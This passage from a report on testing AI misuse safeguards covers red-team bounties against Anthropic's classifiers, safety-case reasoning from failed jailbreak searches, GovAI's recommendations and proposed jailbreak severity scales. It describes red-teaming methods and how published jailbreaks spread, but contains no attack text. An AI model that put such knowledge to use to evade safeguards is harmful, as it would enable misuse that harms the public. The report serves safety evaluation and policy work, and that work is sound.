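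A tester can partly make up for limited time by giving the attackers an advantage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends telling the red team exactly how the safeguards work, or loosening the thresholds at which they block a message. If a looser filter blocks only messages that the normal filter would also block, every attack that beats the normal filter will beat the looser one too. Failing to break the weakened system is then stronger evidence that the normal one is robust. The paper also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, because people who work together may share blind spots.

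### Using the results in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, so the case doesn't depend on the safeguards. In a red-teamed case, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous and uses stress tests to argue that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

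*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through the second kind for a hypothetical developer. A red team estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer enters this estimate in an "uplift model" to calculate how much that effort would deter misuse. The developer then bases its argument on the resulting level of risk, and keeps updating the calculation after release.

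A null result should enter such a risk model as a lower limit on the effort an attack requires. For the production version of Constitutional Classifiers, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak imply an average of at least 580 hours per discovery, at 95% confidence, for people like the bounty participants. As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 people a year would misuse a dialogue system if it had no safeguards, and 2% of them would put in 580 hours. The risk model would then predict about four serious attempts a year. That prediction would be useless as soon as somebody published a working jailbreak, because the other 196 people could copy it. The developer therefore has to watch for new attacks as well as test for them.

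Testing also has to continue because the system changes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it started another invitation-only bounty on that model's classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

### GovAI's recommendations

A safety case from one company is hard to compare with another's if each chooses its own tests. The research organisation GovAI proposes common rules for safeguards against biological misuse. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations to developers:

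| | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, with the rate of false alarms on harmless requests |
| 2 | Report in a standard way how easily users can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do |
| 3 | Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model |
| 4 | State how requirements tighten as a model provides more biological help within a capability tier |
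| 5 | Report how new findings change the assessment and the safeguards |
| 6 | Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable |
| 7 | Add other oversight wherever trusted access relaxes the model's restrictions |

The second recommendation would help most with null results if the standard report included the hours spent, the testers' skill and a positive control. The third recommendation matters because companies may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. Anthropic's bounties tested chatbots on fixed lists of questions, so their results are weak evidence about a version that can use tools.

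GovAI also outlines composite "safeguard levels", which would combine the model's own safeguards with access controls and monitoring after release. Each level would show whether a deployment is adequately protected against particular kinds of attacker. A bounty could then support a claim about lone amateurs without supporting one about a well-funded group.

### Severity ratings for the attacks that succeed

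The Frontier Model Forum's proposed severity ratings, which Ferreira reported on 10 November 2026, could help operators decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak.

Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in July. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily attackers could obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, its level is 0 whatever its other scores.

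Log4Shell, for example, is a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would get a higher rating than one that leads a model to it today, when every scanner detects it, even though the model's behaviour would be the same.

The draft also partly addresses Willison's objection by letting reviewers raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if a single output is dangerous enough, such as one that reveals a critical new flaw in common software. A test that counts only universal jailbreaks would record the same attack as a failure.

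Even with a shared scale, the question of who applies it remains open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee any action.

### Can a failed search justify deployment?

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, accepts that attackers will always be able to exploit the boundary between what a filter allows and what it blocks, but argues that developers can harden their defences enough to keep attacks to a minimum. It cites Anthropic's results of January 2026. On this view, when a serious search for attacks fails, that is evidence that misuse has become difficult, and developers do not have to prove it impossible before deployment. Real attackers also lack some advantages that Anthropic gave its testers. The company left its filters unchanged during the public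 challenge, but in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and fix weaknesses once they were found.

Critics reply that the tests are too short given the stakes. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* discusses a government evaluation in which testers got past a model's safeguards. It argues that in any other industry such a failure would lead to a recall and delay the next product. It adds that real users would probably find more weaknesses, because the testers had limited time and resources. This last point applies equally to a test in which nobody succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) does not say which combination of safeguards is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new kinds of attack.

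The case for deployment is much stronger when the operator can respond to a successful attack. A company that runs the model on its own servers can update a filter within days, so it needs evidence that jailbreaks will be rare and that it will notice them. If it publishes the model's weights, users can run the model without the filter, so a failed search for attacks on the filtered service does not support the release. The ability to respond also helps little if one successful attack could cause a catastrophe before anyone notices it.

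Somebody has to decide how much testing is enough. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes officials improvising when they feared that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. CNAS wants the US government to have a standing process for collecting reports of jailbreaks, assessing their severity and choosing a response. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* finds that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. A company that sets no threshold in advance can stop testing after five days without a successful attack and report that the system passed.
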